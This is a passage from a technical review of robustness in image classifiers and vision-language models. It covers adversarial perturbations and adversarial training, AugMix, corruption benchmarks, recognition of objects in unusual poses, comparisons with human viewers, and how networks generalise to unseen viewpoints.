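η = ε × sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

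The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for every value in the image, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. The method moves every value by the full ε in that direction, regardless of the gradient's size. It needs only one gradient calculation, of the kind used in training. On handwritten digits, with ε at a quarter of the range from black to white, it made one network misclassify 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. People can still read the altered digits easily.

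Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect as the sum of many small changes. Suppose a classifier computes a score by multiplying each of n input values by a weight and adding the results. If each value moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. For a fixed ε, the change in the score therefore grows with the number of input values.

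An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values. If every weight has size 0.01 and each value moves by one step, 1/255, in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If the score is the logarithm of the odds between two classes, this takes the classifier from 95% confidence in the right class to 5%. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. Their typical effect grows only with the square root of the number of values, and here it is about 0.015, nearly 400 times smaller. Training on random noise is therefore a poor defence. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on the digits, the error rate under attack was still 86% to 90%.

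Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common deep network designs behave almost linearly because that makes them easier to train. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by computing exactly how networks behave along the line from an image to its adversarial version. A ReLU network is made of many linear pieces, and this line crossed a large number of them, usually more than a line in a random direction did. This refutes the strict form of the explanation, in which the network is linear all the way to the adversarial image. A weaker form of the addition argument can still hold, because small contributions can also add up in a nonlinear function.

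### Patterns that people cannot see

The arithmetic does not explain why training gives weight to such faint patterns. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that it does so because the patterns are useful. They define a *feature* as any function g that turns an image x into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y × g(x) is positive on average. It is *robustly* useful if the average stays positive even after an adversary has made the worst allowed change to each image. A useful feature that fails this test is *non-robust*. Ordinary training rewards robust and non-robust features equally.

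In their main experiment, they picked a wrong class at random for each training photograph, computed a tiny change that made an ordinary network choose that class, and stored the altered photograph with the wrong label. For example, a photograph of a dog might be altered so that the network answered "cat", then labelled "cat". To a person, the result is a set of ordinary photographs with meaningless labels. They then trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs.

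On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10% accuracy and normal training gives 95.3%, the new network scored 63.3%. A little of this could come from visible features that the alteration had slightly strengthened. A harsher version of the experiment rules that out by giving every class a fixed wrong label, so that all dogs are labelled "cat", for example. Anything the network learned from the visible dogs would now lower its score, yet it still reached 43.7%. The tiny changes must therefore contain patterns that also predict the right class in real photographs. This would explain why an image computed to fool one network often fools another, since both have learned similar patterns from similar data.

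Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that all adversarial examples arise this way, and they cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed some from which a network can learn nothing useful. Their account is compatible with the addition argument, because it explains why networks learn faint patterns, while the addition argument explains how small changes to many pixels can have a large effect.

### AugMix

For accidental damage, one remedy is to train on more varied alterations, so that the network cannot simply memorise a few. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, do this as follows each time an image comes up in training:

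1. Make three altered copies, each with a chain of one to three random operations, such as a rotation or a reduction in the number of colours.
2. Blend the three copies into one picture, using random weights.
3. Blend that picture with the original, again in a random proportion. This keeps the result recognisable, which a long chain of operations would not.
4. Repeat the first three steps to get a second mixed picture.
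5. Run the original and both mixed pictures through the network, and train on the loss

L(p₀, y) + λ × ⅓ [KL(p₀‖M) + KL(p₁‖M) + KL(p₂‖M)]

Here p₀, p₁ and p₂ are the network's predicted probabilities for the three pictures, and M is their average. KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. λ sets the weight of the second term, a penalty that is zero only if all three predictions agree. This encourages the network to give consistent predictions as well as correct ones.

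Hendrycks and colleagues left out every operation that resembles one of the 15 test corruptions. Averaged over four architectures, the error rate fell from 29.0% to 12.5% on a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, and from 55.6% to 38.3% on a corrupted version of the 100-class CIFAR-100. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images did not fall. The main drawback is the extra computation, since each training step processes three images instead of one.

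### Adversarial training

The remedy for worst-case changes is to train on them. *Adversarial training* replaces the ordinary loss for each image with the highest loss that an adversary can reach within the limit, and chooses the weights that minimise

average over training images of max L(f(x + δ), y), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network, so training approximates it. For each image, it takes a small step in the direction of the gradient's sign, pulls back any value outside the permitted range, and repeats this several times. It then updates the weights using the altered image. The method resembles training on the worst of ten random rotations, except that gradients guide the search.

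Goodfellow and colleagues used an early, single-step version of adversarial training. It cut the error rate on their attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9% and slightly lowered the error rate on clean digits. On harder images, clean accuracy usually falls, as the account of Ilyas and colleagues predicts, because the network has to give up fragile but informative patterns. Training also takes about ten times as long, according to Hendrycks and colleagues.

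Many published defences have failed against attacks that their inventors did not try. *RobustBench* (2020) therefore set up a public leaderboard that tests every network with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Three defences on its CIFAR-10 list keep less than 1% accuracy. The figures below are percentages, and the limit is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
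|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 94.8 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training, 2018 | 87.1 | 44.0 |
| CIFAR-10, leading entry, 2024 | 93.7 | 73.7 |
| CIFAR-10, pair of networks, 2024 | 95.2 | 69.7 |
| ImageNet, Swin-L (a large transformer) | 79.7 | 62.3 |

The CIFAR-10 rows are from RobustBench. The ImageNet row is from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), which used a sample of 1,000 photographs. The leading CIFAR-10 entry seems to lose almost no accuracy on clean images, but it is a much larger network than the ordinary one in the first row and was trained on 300 million extra synthetic images. An invisible or barely visible change still turns its right answer into a wrong one for about one test image in five. Progress on RobustBench has also slowed. *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 robust CIFAR-10 models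 there, none newer than 2024. The leading CIFAR-100 entry is from 2023 and scores 75.2% on clean images and 42.7% under attack.

Adversarial training offers little protection against ordinary image corruption. In the AugMix experiments, it lowered the error rate on corrupted CIFAR-10 images only from 29.0% to 27.2%. It also doesn't make networks classify images as people do. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images that pairs of robust ImageNet networks classify differently, and had 60 people choose between the two answers. Each network matched people's choices about half the time, largely because exactly one network in each pair can agree with any given person. A fairer comparison used 17 other robust networks that were not involved in making the images. They agreed with people 67% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81% of the time.

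### Corruptions and vision-language models

Vision-language models have very different weaknesses from the older classifiers. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested open models from four families, with 4 to 30 billion weights, on 49 kinds of alteration. They applied 42 of these at three severities and the other seven, such as turning the picture upside down, in a single form. The table gives the average loss in accuracy for nine models on MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions on which they score 85% to 91% with clean images.

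| Alteration | Loss (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Strong darkening | 1.6 |
| Removing colour | 3.2 |
| Mirroring left to right | 6.9 |
| Mild frosted-glass blur | 8.1 |
| Inverting the colours | 10.1 |
| Turning upside down | 10.3 |

Strong *upsampling*, which enlarges the image by interpolating between pixels, and elastic distortion caused the largest losses, up to 34 points. Noise and JPEG compression caused much smaller losses. Models lost no more than one point under most of the mild alterations. How bad an altered image looks is a poor predictor of the loss, and mild glass blur even caused a larger loss than strong glass blur. Larger models were not reliably more robust.

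Saxena and colleagues suspect that glass blur and elastic distortion do more harm than darkening because vision transformers start from image patches. Both distortions rearrange details within and between patches, while darkening leaves them in place. They did not test this explanation directly, and it cannot be complete, because ResNet-50, a convolutional network, had also improved least over AlexNet on frosted-glass blur and elastic distortion. The figures for mirroring also need caution, because mirroring a picture can change the right answer to a question about left and right.

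A small drop in accuracy can also mean that a model hardly needed the image. When Saxena and colleagues removed the images, accuracy fell by 47 points on average on MMBench but by only 12 on MMMU-Pro, a set of harder, university-style questions. Strong upsampling lowered accuracy by far fewer points on MMMU-Pro than on MMBench, but it removed nearly three quarters of what the images contributed on MMMU-Pro, compared with about two thirds on MMBench.

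## Familiar objects in unusual poses

Turning an object can reveal parts of it that were hidden, which shifting or blurring its picture cannot do. When a bus tips over, its underside comes into view, its roof may disappear, and its outline changes. A photograph of an upright bus doesn't show the underside, so rearranging its pixels can't produce the new view. To test networks on turned objects, researchers therefore need either 3D computer models or photographs of real objects that have been turned over.

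### Random poses of 3D models

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) used 3D models of 30 objects from ImageNet's classes: 20 vehicles, such as school buses and fire engines, and 10 street objects, such as traffic lights. They drew each object on a plain background with a *renderer*, a program that computes what a camera would record.

Six numbers describe an object's pose. Three give its position (left or right, up or down, near or far), and the other three are angles. *Yaw* turns a vehicle the way steering does, *pitch* raises or lowers its nose, and *roll* tips it onto its side.

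Computer-drawn pictures differ from photographs even when the pose is normal, so Alcorn and colleagues first tested upright objects, rotated about the vertical axis in 30° steps at three distances. Inception-v3, a convolutional network from Google, classified 83% of these pictures correctly, compared with 77% of ImageNet's photographs. The researchers then chose all six pose numbers at random, requiring only that the object's centre stay in view. The network's accuracy on the median object was 3.09%.

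That figure reflects changes in distance as well as rotation, and most of the correct answers came from poses close to the camera. To separate the causes better, Alcorn and colleagues took 100 random poses of each object that the network had classified correctly and changed one pose parameter at a time to a new random value. The median error rate across objects was 81% for a random roll, 83% for a random pitch and 69% for a random yaw. Changing only the distance also caused errors 81% of the time, while moving the object sideways or up and down caused errors 42% to 49% of the time. Yaw may be the least harmful rotation because people photograph vehicles from all sides but nearly always upright.

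Small rotations could cause an error. Across 100 random values for each angle, the smallest change that caused one was typically 8° for pitch, 9° for roll and 10° for yaw.

Alcorn and colleagues also searched for poses that would produce a particular wrong answer, t. The search maximises f_t(R(w)), where w is the pose, R(w) the rendered picture, and f_t the network's probability for class t. Standard renderers do not provide a gradient to follow, but one can estimate it by changing each number in the pose slightly in both directions, rendering both pictures and comparing the losses:

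slope ≈ [L(w + h/2) − L(w − h/2)] / h

Here h is 0.001. Starting from the best of several hundred random poses, 100 of these steps produced the intended wrong answer in 92% of trials, compared with 78% for random search. The targets for each object were the 50 wrong answers that had occurred most often.

AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of the poses that Inception-v3 got wrong with high confidence, and ResNet-50 misclassified 99.4%. Pixel-level attacks transfer between networks in a similar way, but the overlap here is weaker evidence of transfer than it looks, because AlexNet also misclassified 99.7% of random poses. The networks seldom made the same mistake, as only 10% of AlexNet's wrong labels and 28% of ResNet-50's matched those of Inception-v3. YOLOv3, an object detector trained on a different image dataset, failed on 75.5% of the same poses.

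Alcorn and colleagues suggest that ImageNet lacks unusual poses, and that networks may also be fragile near the poses it does contain. Tests on pretrained networks cannot easily separate these two explanations, so other researchers train networks on views they choose themselves.

### ObjectNet

Photographs of real objects avoid the doubts about rendering. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid nearly 6,000 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to photograph things in their homes. They aimed to break the links between objects and their usual settings that a network can use as shortcuts.

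A phone app described an object to workers in a few words, without showing an example that might steer them towards a typical one. It then randomly assigned one of four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), one of three camera positions (above, to the side or at 45°) and one of 50 rotations. To explain the rotation, the app displayed a box with two labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, and animated it turning into position. The box stayed on the camera screen so that workers could line up the object with it, which they did to within about 20°. Of 95,824 photographs, Barbu and colleagues kept 50,000, covering 313 classes. Many of the rejected images were photographs of a screen, taken by workers who did not have the object.

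ObjectNet has no training set, and its licence forbids training on the images. Barbu and colleagues tested six networks trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet to designs from 2018, on the 113 classes the two datasets share. Accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on the same classes in ImageNet. Better networks scored higher on both datasets, but the gap did not close. In a preliminary test, seven people were asked which objects were present in a scene, and they were right about 95% of the time.

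To find out what caused the drop, Barbu and colleagues compared ResNet-152's accuracy across object rotations, backgrounds and camera positions. Accuracy differed by about 20 percentage points between the best and worst rotations. The gap was about 15 points for backgrounds and about the same for camera positions. These gaps probably overstate the effects, because the researchers ranked the settings separately for each class before averaging. With only about 160 images per class, some settings would rank higher by chance.

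Retraining provides better evidence that ObjectNet's unfamiliar style of photograph doesn't fully explain its difficulty. Barbu and colleagues made a one-time exception to their rule against training on ObjectNet and retrained ResNet-152's last layer on some of the images. Eight images per class raised accuracy by 10 points, from 29% to 39%, whereas the same number had typically added about 37 points on 11 other datasets. With 64 images per class, accuracy on ObjectNet reached 50%.

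Borji (2021), in *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, objected that the ObjectNet test did not separate recognising an object from finding it. ImageNet photographs usually show one object close up, while many ObjectNet photographs show several, only one of which counts as the right answer. If the label is "teapot", a network that names the table under it is marked wrong. Accepting the right label anywhere in the network's top five guesses helps, but a cluttered room can contain more than five objects.

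Borji drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 ObjectNet photographs from classes shared with ImageNet, and gave the networks only the contents of the box. Accuracy was 10 to 15 percentage points higher than the published figures for the full photographs. Borji's own code gave lower scores on the full photographs, and compared with those, the boxes added 20 to 30 points. Accuracy on bananas rose from 27% to 70%. The networks still did much worse than on ImageNet. Borji also found that many ObjectNet images are hard for people, and these tended to be hard for the networks too.

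Part of the remaining gap might appear on any new test set. Borji cites Recht and colleagues, who collected new photographs using ImageNet's original procedure and found that the best networks lost about 11 points on them. If these effects are additive, which is far from certain, roughly 15 to 25 of the original 40 to 45 points are due to rotation, background and camera position combined.

### Larger networks and more photographs

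Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, used 3D models to test 38 newer networks. They rendered 17 objects, including a cannon, a forklift and a park bench, and rotated each about one axis at a time against two natural backgrounds and a grey one. They chose objects that ResNet-50 classified correctly more than 90% of the time when within 10° of upright, so a network's failures at larger angles are mostly due to the rotation.

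Every network did worse on turned objects, by 14.5 to 45.5 percentage points and by 29.5 on average. The amount of training data mattered, but architecture and the use of human labels in training made little consistent difference. Networks trained only on ImageNet's standard 1,000 classes had the largest drops, and Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, a very large convolutional network trained on 300 million images, did best.

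But more training images were not enough on their own. SWAG, trained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures, did not beat EfficientNet-L2, perhaps because its training images were only cropped and mirrored, while EfficientNet-L2's were also rotated and skewed. A smaller EfficientNet trained on the same 300 million images as EfficientNet-L2 did no better than many networks trained on far fewer images. CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images, was an exception to the trend, but unlike the other large models it was not trained further on ImageNet's classes.

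Rotating training images in the plane of the picture prepares a network for tilted images but doesn't show it the back or underside of objects. Accordingly, the EfficientNets were very robust when the whole image rotated and less so when the object turned in depth. Networks generally did worst at 90° from upright, not at 180°.

The background also affected weak and strong networks in opposite ways. When an object rotated within the picture plane, weak networks did better if the background stayed upright, while the strongest did better if it rotated too. Abbas and Deny think the weak networks were using familiar features of the background, and that the mismatch between a level background and a tilted object made the strong ones perform worse. The strongest networks were also the only ones to improve when a grey background replaced the natural ones.

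Errors compound when several things change at once. Abbas and Deny combined rotation about all three axes with a change in the object's size and found that, for most networks, a simple product predicted the result:

accuracy with both changes ≈ accuracy with rotation only × accuracy with resizing only

By this rule, a network that is 80% accurate on rotated objects and 70% accurate on resized ones will be about 56% accurate on objects that are both. A network that is fairly accurate under each change alone can therefore do badly in a scene that combines many of them. Measured accuracy fell by 24.5 to 78.2 percentage points from normal poses to unusual ones, and the best network was still right about 75% of the time.

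Ordinary changes of viewpoint reduce accuracy much less than unusual poses do. Abbas and Deny also tested networks on photographs from a collection made by people walking round everyday objects with a camera, which rarely shows the objects upside down. Accuracy averaged only 5.2 percentage points lower than on newly collected ImageNet-style photographs of the same classes, and four networks trained on very large datasets did almost equally well on both.

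### Attacking and training with viewpoints

Engineers can add noise or blur to training images with a few lines of code. Unusual poses are harder to add, according to Abbas and Deny, because someone would have to photograph a very large number of objects in strange positions or render them from a collection of high-quality 3D models much larger than any available at the time.

Training a network on unusual poses of a small collection of objects is not enough to make it reliably recognise other objects of the same classes in such poses. Alcorn and colleagues added pictures of their 30 objects in misclassified poses to AlexNet's training data. The median error rate on random poses of those objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%, but on seven other objects from the same classes it fell only from 99.8% to 89.2%.

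Later work relied less on ready-made 3D models. ViewFool, an attack that Yinpeng Dong and colleagues published in 2022, starts from photographs of an object taken from many sides. It fits a *neural radiance field* to them, a function that gives the colour and density at every point in space and can therefore be used to render the object from new camera positions. The attack then searches for a range of camera positions that make a classifier fail, because a failure that needed one exact position would be hard to reproduce with a real camera.

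Viewpoint-adversarial training aims to make networks robust to unusual viewpoints by alternating between finding viewpoints with a high loss and updating the network on views from them. It adapts the scheme used in adversarial training against pixel changes. Ruan and colleagues used this approach, and it improved invariance to viewpoint more than the usual rotation of training images did, according to *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (Lilova, Bibo and colleagues, 2025).

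Lilova and colleagues measured how stable the internal features of seven large vision transformers are when the viewpoint changes, without retraining the models. They stored the features of image patches from known camera angles, each labelled with the type of object it belonged to. For a photograph from a new angle, they labelled each patch according to the 30 most similar stored patches, then scored the overlap between predicted and true object regions from 0 to 1. When the stored angles were 0°, 30°, 60° and 90° and the new ones lay in between, DINOv3 scored 0.809. When only views from 0° were stored and the new angles went up to 90°, it still scored 0.773. Another model, TIPS, fell from 0.667 to 0.462. Most of each model's drop in score came with the first small changes of angle. DINOv3's training does not use viewpoint attacks, so broad training on images can evidently produce fairly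 stable features without them, but stability varies greatly between models.

### People and networks on the same pictures

People also find a cannon hard to recognise end-on, so the drops above need a human baseline. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) provided one in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, using 3D models of 51 objects on an empty background. They rendered each object upright and in 180 random rotations, then ran EfficientNet-L2 on all the images. For each object, they kept the upright image, a rotated image that EfficientNet classified correctly and, if there was one, a rotated image that it misclassified. EfficientNet made no errors on six objects, so the set has 51 + 51 + 45 = 147 images.

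Each question offered the correct name and a wrong one, so random guessing would score 50%. The wrong name was EfficientNet's own answer when EfficientNet had answered incorrectly, and otherwise usually its second-ranked answer.

Twelve of the 24 participants saw each picture for 40 milliseconds, and the other twelve saw it for 150. Half a second of flickering coloured squares followed immediately, which interrupts the brain's processing of the picture. Participants then answered without a time limit. Afterwards everyone repeated the test with the pictures left on screen, taking an average of two seconds per answer. Ollikka and colleagues gave the same answer choices to five image classifiers and seven vision-language models. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

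| Who or what answered | Upright | Turned |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| SWAG, the best of the five | 100 | 70.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |

The rotated pictures evidently contain enough information to identify the objects, because people who had time to look got almost all of them right. Unfamiliarity with rendered images does not explain the classifiers' errors either, because all five scored between 91% and 100% on pictures within 10° of upright.

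Ollikka and colleagues point out that their own test is biased, because they chose nearly half of the turned pictures for EfficientNet's failure on them, and other networks tend to fail on the same ones. On the turned pictures that EfficientNet got right, the five classifiers averaged 80%, with SWAG at 82%. On those it got wrong, they averaged 54%, little better than guessing. People scored close to 100% on both groups, so the gap between people and networks is real, but its size depends on the share of pictures from each group. EfficientNet fails on only about 15% of random poses. Weighting the two groups to match that rate would raise the classifiers' average from 67% to about 76%.

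Cutting off processing at 40 milliseconds reduced people's accuracy on turned objects to about the classifiers' level, so the brain's first, rapid pass over an image may work like a classifier. These classifiers pass information through their layers once, in a fixed number of steps, however difficult the picture is. The brain can also send signals back from later areas to earlier ones, and other experiments suggest that this starts to matter after roughly 80 milliseconds.

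Similar accuracy doesn't imply similar processing, however, so Ollikka and colleagues compared which pictures each side got wrong. Two observers who are right on shares p and q of the pictures will agree (both right or both wrong) by chance on a share

c = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

Consistency is measured as κ = (observed agreement − c) / (1 − c), where c is the agreement expected by chance. If two observers are each right 70% of the time, c is 0.58, and an observed agreement of 79% gives κ = 0.5, halfway from chance to perfect agreement. The classifiers' errors were significantly more consistent with one another than with those of people who had 40 milliseconds. The classifiers labelled a folded stretcher a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matches, while most people recognised it from its overall structure. People with little time had trouble with a jellyfish shaped roughly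 like a lampshade, but the classifiers identified it, apparently from its surface pattern. These explanations of single pictures are speculative, though they fit the bias towards texture over shape that Geirhos and colleagues measured.

Google's Gemini 1.5 models did almost as well as people with unlimited time, with Gemini 1.5 Pro scoring 96.6%. Ollikka and colleagues could not determine why. A vision-language model receives both names before answering and may use them to reinterpret the picture, whereas a classifier computes its usual 1,000 scores and the experimenter compares two of them. But GPT-4o and Claude also received the names and did worse, so Gemini's advantage may come from its training data.

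### Naming, matching and measuring

Naming a rotated object, recognising that two pictures show the same object, and judging how far it has turned are different abilities, and a model can be excellent at one and poor at another. Headlines about "rotation" often don't make clear which ability a test measured.

Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, showed a model pairs of pictures and asked whether rotating the first could give the second. It could in half of the pairs, and in the rest the second picture was a rotated version of something else. All the rotations were flat, like turning a sheet of paper on a desk, so nothing new came into view. The table gives the percentage of pairs for which the model answered "yes".

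| Pictures | GPT-5.2, true pairs | GPT-5.2, false pairs | Gemini 2.5 Pro, true pairs | Gemini 2.5 Pro, false pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 99 | 0 | 85 | 0 |
| Sketches of objects | 85 | 0 | 73 | 0 |
| Handwritten characters from 50 scripts | 70 | 19 | 55 | 1 |
| Handwritten English letters | 39 | 3 | 37 | 0 |
| Printed English letters | 53 | 5 | 79 | 0 |

GPT-5.2 matched 99% of rotated photographs but only 70% of rotated characters, most of them from scripts that few people can read. Qiu and colleagues conclude that models recognise the content and infer the match from that, without comparing shapes. The difference between photographs and sketches of the same kinds of object supports this conclusion, but the results for letters fit less well. The English alphabet must have appeared very often in GPT-5.2's training data, yet the model accepted fewer true pairs of English letters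 than of unfamiliar characters. It also answered "yes" more often to unfamiliar characters in general, including 19% of the false pairs. The rotations also differed, with photographs turned by 90°, 180° or 270° and characters by 10° to 90°.

Some of the failures may come from how a model interprets the question. When given two worked examples, one of a true pair and one of a false pair, GPT-5.2 accepted 85% of true pairs in the Malayalam script, compared with 34% without the examples, and rejected false pairs almost as well as before. The same examples did not help Gemini 2.5 Pro.

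The gap between naming an object and recognising that it has been rotated is clearest in smaller open models. Qwen3-VL-8B named the object in every pair of photographs when given seven options, but accepted only 0.5% of the true pairs as rotations of each other. It answered "no" for almost every pair. The naming task was easier than the perfect score suggests, because one picture in each pair was the unrotated original.

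In *Rotated, but How Far?*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested the measurement of rotation with OR-Bench, a set of 2,109 questions about photographs of 73 products on a turntable. The camera took a picture at every 5° of rotation, so the exact angle is known. The products stay upright and turn only about their vertical axis, so the views are much less unusual than those used by Alcorn and colleagues or Ollikka and colleagues. This table shows the percentage of correct answers on five of the eight tasks.

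| Task | Average of 12 models | GPT-5.4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the object rotated at all? | 87.8 | 97.9 | 100 |
| By less than 90°, exactly 90° or more? | 37.9 | 40.3 | 93.3 |
| By a small, medium or large angle? | 40.5 | 53.1 | 88.9 |
| By which of nine angles? | 21.7 | 34.6 | 56.5 |
| What will it look like after a given turn? | 29.8 | 37.5 | 87.2 |

On the questions with three possible answers, guessing gives 33.3%, so the average model can hardly judge the size of a turn. GPT-5.4, the newest model in the comparison but no longer OpenAI's latest, does somewhat better but is far behind people. The high scores for detecting rotation are weaker evidence than they seem. With one photograph per angle, an unrotated pair apparently consists of the same photograph twice, so a model can pass by detecting any difference between the two pictures.

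When models had to give an exact angle, they mostly gave familiar numbers. Wang and colleagues examined three open models closely and found that at least 92% of their answers were 0°, 90° or 180°. The models could usually tell whether an object had been turned, and tended to answer 90° if it had. Rounding would instead give 0° for an object turned by 30°. With the pictures removed, the models gave the same three angles at least as often.

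Other tests of orientation give similar results. *Seeing Isn't Orienting* (Tasnim, Nichols and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 vision-language models on 33,656 multiple-choice questions, such as whether a car faces towards the camera or at what angle it stands. The best scores were 54.2% on questions about broad categories and 45.0% on questions about exact amounts. Naming the object is enough for sorting a photo library, but a robot reaching for a cup must also detect which way the handle points.

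For OR-Bench, at least part of the problem is how the models use what they have already computed. Wang and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier to read the size of a turn from the same internal numbers that three open models use to produce their answers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the classifier beat the models' own answers about small, medium and large turns by 17 to 19 points. They then built a small decoder that extracts such information from an early layer of the model's image encoder and adds it to the question as text. This raised the models' average score over the eight tasks by 7.9 to 12.6 percentage points without changing their weights.

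## Training on some viewpoints and testing on others

Several groups have trained networks from scratch on selected views to find out how far the networks can generalise beyond them. The networks worked on some new views and failed on others, depending partly on how other objects were shown during training.

### New pairings of familiar objects and angles

Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and How CNNs Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Category-Viewpoint Combinations*, asked whether a network trained on a Ford Thunderbird from the front and a Mitsubishi Lancer from the side could recognise a Thunderbird from the side. They arranged their images in a grid with a row for each category and a column for each viewpoint. The Biased-Cars dataset consists of realistic computer-generated street scenes with five car models. They divided the quarter turn from front to side into five bins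 of 18°, which gives 25 combinations. They also used six categories and six angles from iLab-2M, a dataset of photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable.

For the test, they held out one cell in every row and every column, so each car and each angle still appeared in training, but never in the held-out pairings. They varied the number of remaining cells used for training and kept the total number of images fixed, at 3,400 for the cars and 70,000 for the toys. For the cars, this gives 680 images per combination of car and angle with five combinations, but only 170 with 20.

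Each network had to identify both the category and the viewpoint. As training covered more combinations, accuracy on new images of those combinations fell somewhat, because each class had become more varied, but accuracy on the held-out combinations rose substantially. The added combinations might have helped only because they included angles closer to the held-out ones, so Madan and colleagues ran a version that started with the closest angles and added increasingly distant ones. Accuracy on the held-out combinations still rose.

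Generalisation to held-out combinations also depended on the network's design. Engineers often use one set of layers for two related tasks and split the network only near the end, expecting each task to help the other. This shared design did as well as two entirely separate networks, or slightly better, on combinations from training, so an in-distribution test would have given no reason to choose separate networks. But the separate networks did much better on held-out combinations with all five types of CNN. Size doesn't explain this, since a pair of narrow separate networks did better than a shared network with eight times as many neurons.

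Madan and colleagues looked for the cause in individual neurons. For each neuron in the last convolutional layer, they averaged its response in every cell of the grid and scaled the results from 0 to 1. They then computed

selectivity S = (â − ā) / (â + ā)

invariance I = 1 − (highest response − lowest response)

specialisation = √(S × I)

Here â is the neuron's average response to the category that excites it most, and ā is its average response to all the others. The highest and lowest responses are those to the preferred category across viewpoints. Suppose a neuron's response to the Thunderbird varies between 0.7 and 0.9 with the viewing angle and averages 0.8, while its response to other cars averages 0.2. Then S is 0.6, I is 0.8 and the specialisation score is 0.69. A neuron can also specialise in one viewpoint, regardless of the car.

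No neuron can be both selective for category and invariant to it, so a shared network has to divide its neurons between the two tasks, and the split is about even. Specialisation scores were higher in separate networks. They also rose with the number of training combinations, as did accuracy on the held-out combinations, but this correlation doesn't prove that specialisation causes the better accuracy.

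### Which unseen orientations a network can reach

A quarter turn around a car is a small part of all possible rotations. Cooper, Harari and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*, covered the full range. They trained networks to tell apart 50 objects of one kind, such as aeroplanes, so guessing would be right 2% of the time. During training, the networks saw between 10 and 40 of the aeroplanes in every orientation and the others only in a narrow band of orientations, such as nose down. They then tested the networks on this second group in all the remaining orientations.

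The networks saw some aeroplanes in every orientation during training and the others in only a limited band. Increasing the number seen in every orientation improved recognition of the others, but only in certain orientations. The networks could recognise an aeroplane if its orientation was close to its training band, or if the view looked like a training image rotated within the image plane. In some cases they also recognised views with a matching silhouette, such as an aeroplane from behind after training on the front. In the remaining orientations, accuracy was at or below chance, even though the networks had seen up to 40 other aeroplanes in them.

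Cooper and colleagues turned this pattern into a formula. Any two orientations differ by a single turn through some angle φ about some axis e. If c is the direction in which the camera points, then

closeness = 1 − φ/180°

flatness = |c · e|

where c and e have length 1. Flatness is 1 when the axis points straight at the camera, so that the turn only rotates the picture, and 0 when the axis is at right angles to that direction. For each unseen orientation, the formula takes the highest value of each measure over all orientations in the training band, and adds similar terms for silhouettes. Its predictions had a correlation of more than 0.8 with the networks' accuracy across orientations. Flatness became a better predictor as more objects appeared in every orientation, while closeness became a worse one. The additional experience had mainly taught the networks to handle flat rotations.

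The results were similar for two ordinary CNNs, a vision transformer and a network with feedback connections modelled on the brain. Pretraining on ImageNet made little difference. The effect also carried over between kinds of object, from aeroplanes to abstract shapes made of blocks.

Cooper and colleagues think that neurons learn to respond to a feature in many orientations by training on objects shown in all of those orientations, and then respond to the same feature on other objects. They are less sure why this works only for rotations within the image plane, but they guess that it is because turning an object in depth hides some of its parts behind others.

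### Three theories of recognition

Siddiqui, Krueger and Breuel (2023), in *Investigating the Nature of 3D Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks to identify individual paperclips among 10,000 computer-drawn ones. Each paperclip was a randomly bent wire with eight corners, a shape that hardly hides any of its own parts. The paperclips turned only about a vertical axis in training, but about any of three axes in the test. Siddiqui and colleagues compared the results with three theories from research on vision.

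| Theory | How it handles a new view | Where it should succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Full 3D recognition | Builds a 3D model from a few views and turns it to fit the picture | Everywhere |
| Pure 2D matching | Finds the most similar training view | Close to a training view, whatever the axis |
| Linear combination of views | Calculates the new view from several training views | All the way round the axis used in training |

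The third theory relies on some simple geometry. Suppose a corner of the wire is a distance x to the right of the vertical axis and z in front of it. After a turn by an angle θ, its horizontal position in a picture taken from far away is

h(θ) = x cos θ + z sin θ

and its height stays the same. Two views determine all the others. For example, h(90°) = 2 × h(30°) − 1.73 × h(0°) for every corner of every paperclip. A system that combined views in this way could calculate a view 60° beyond the last one it had trained on.

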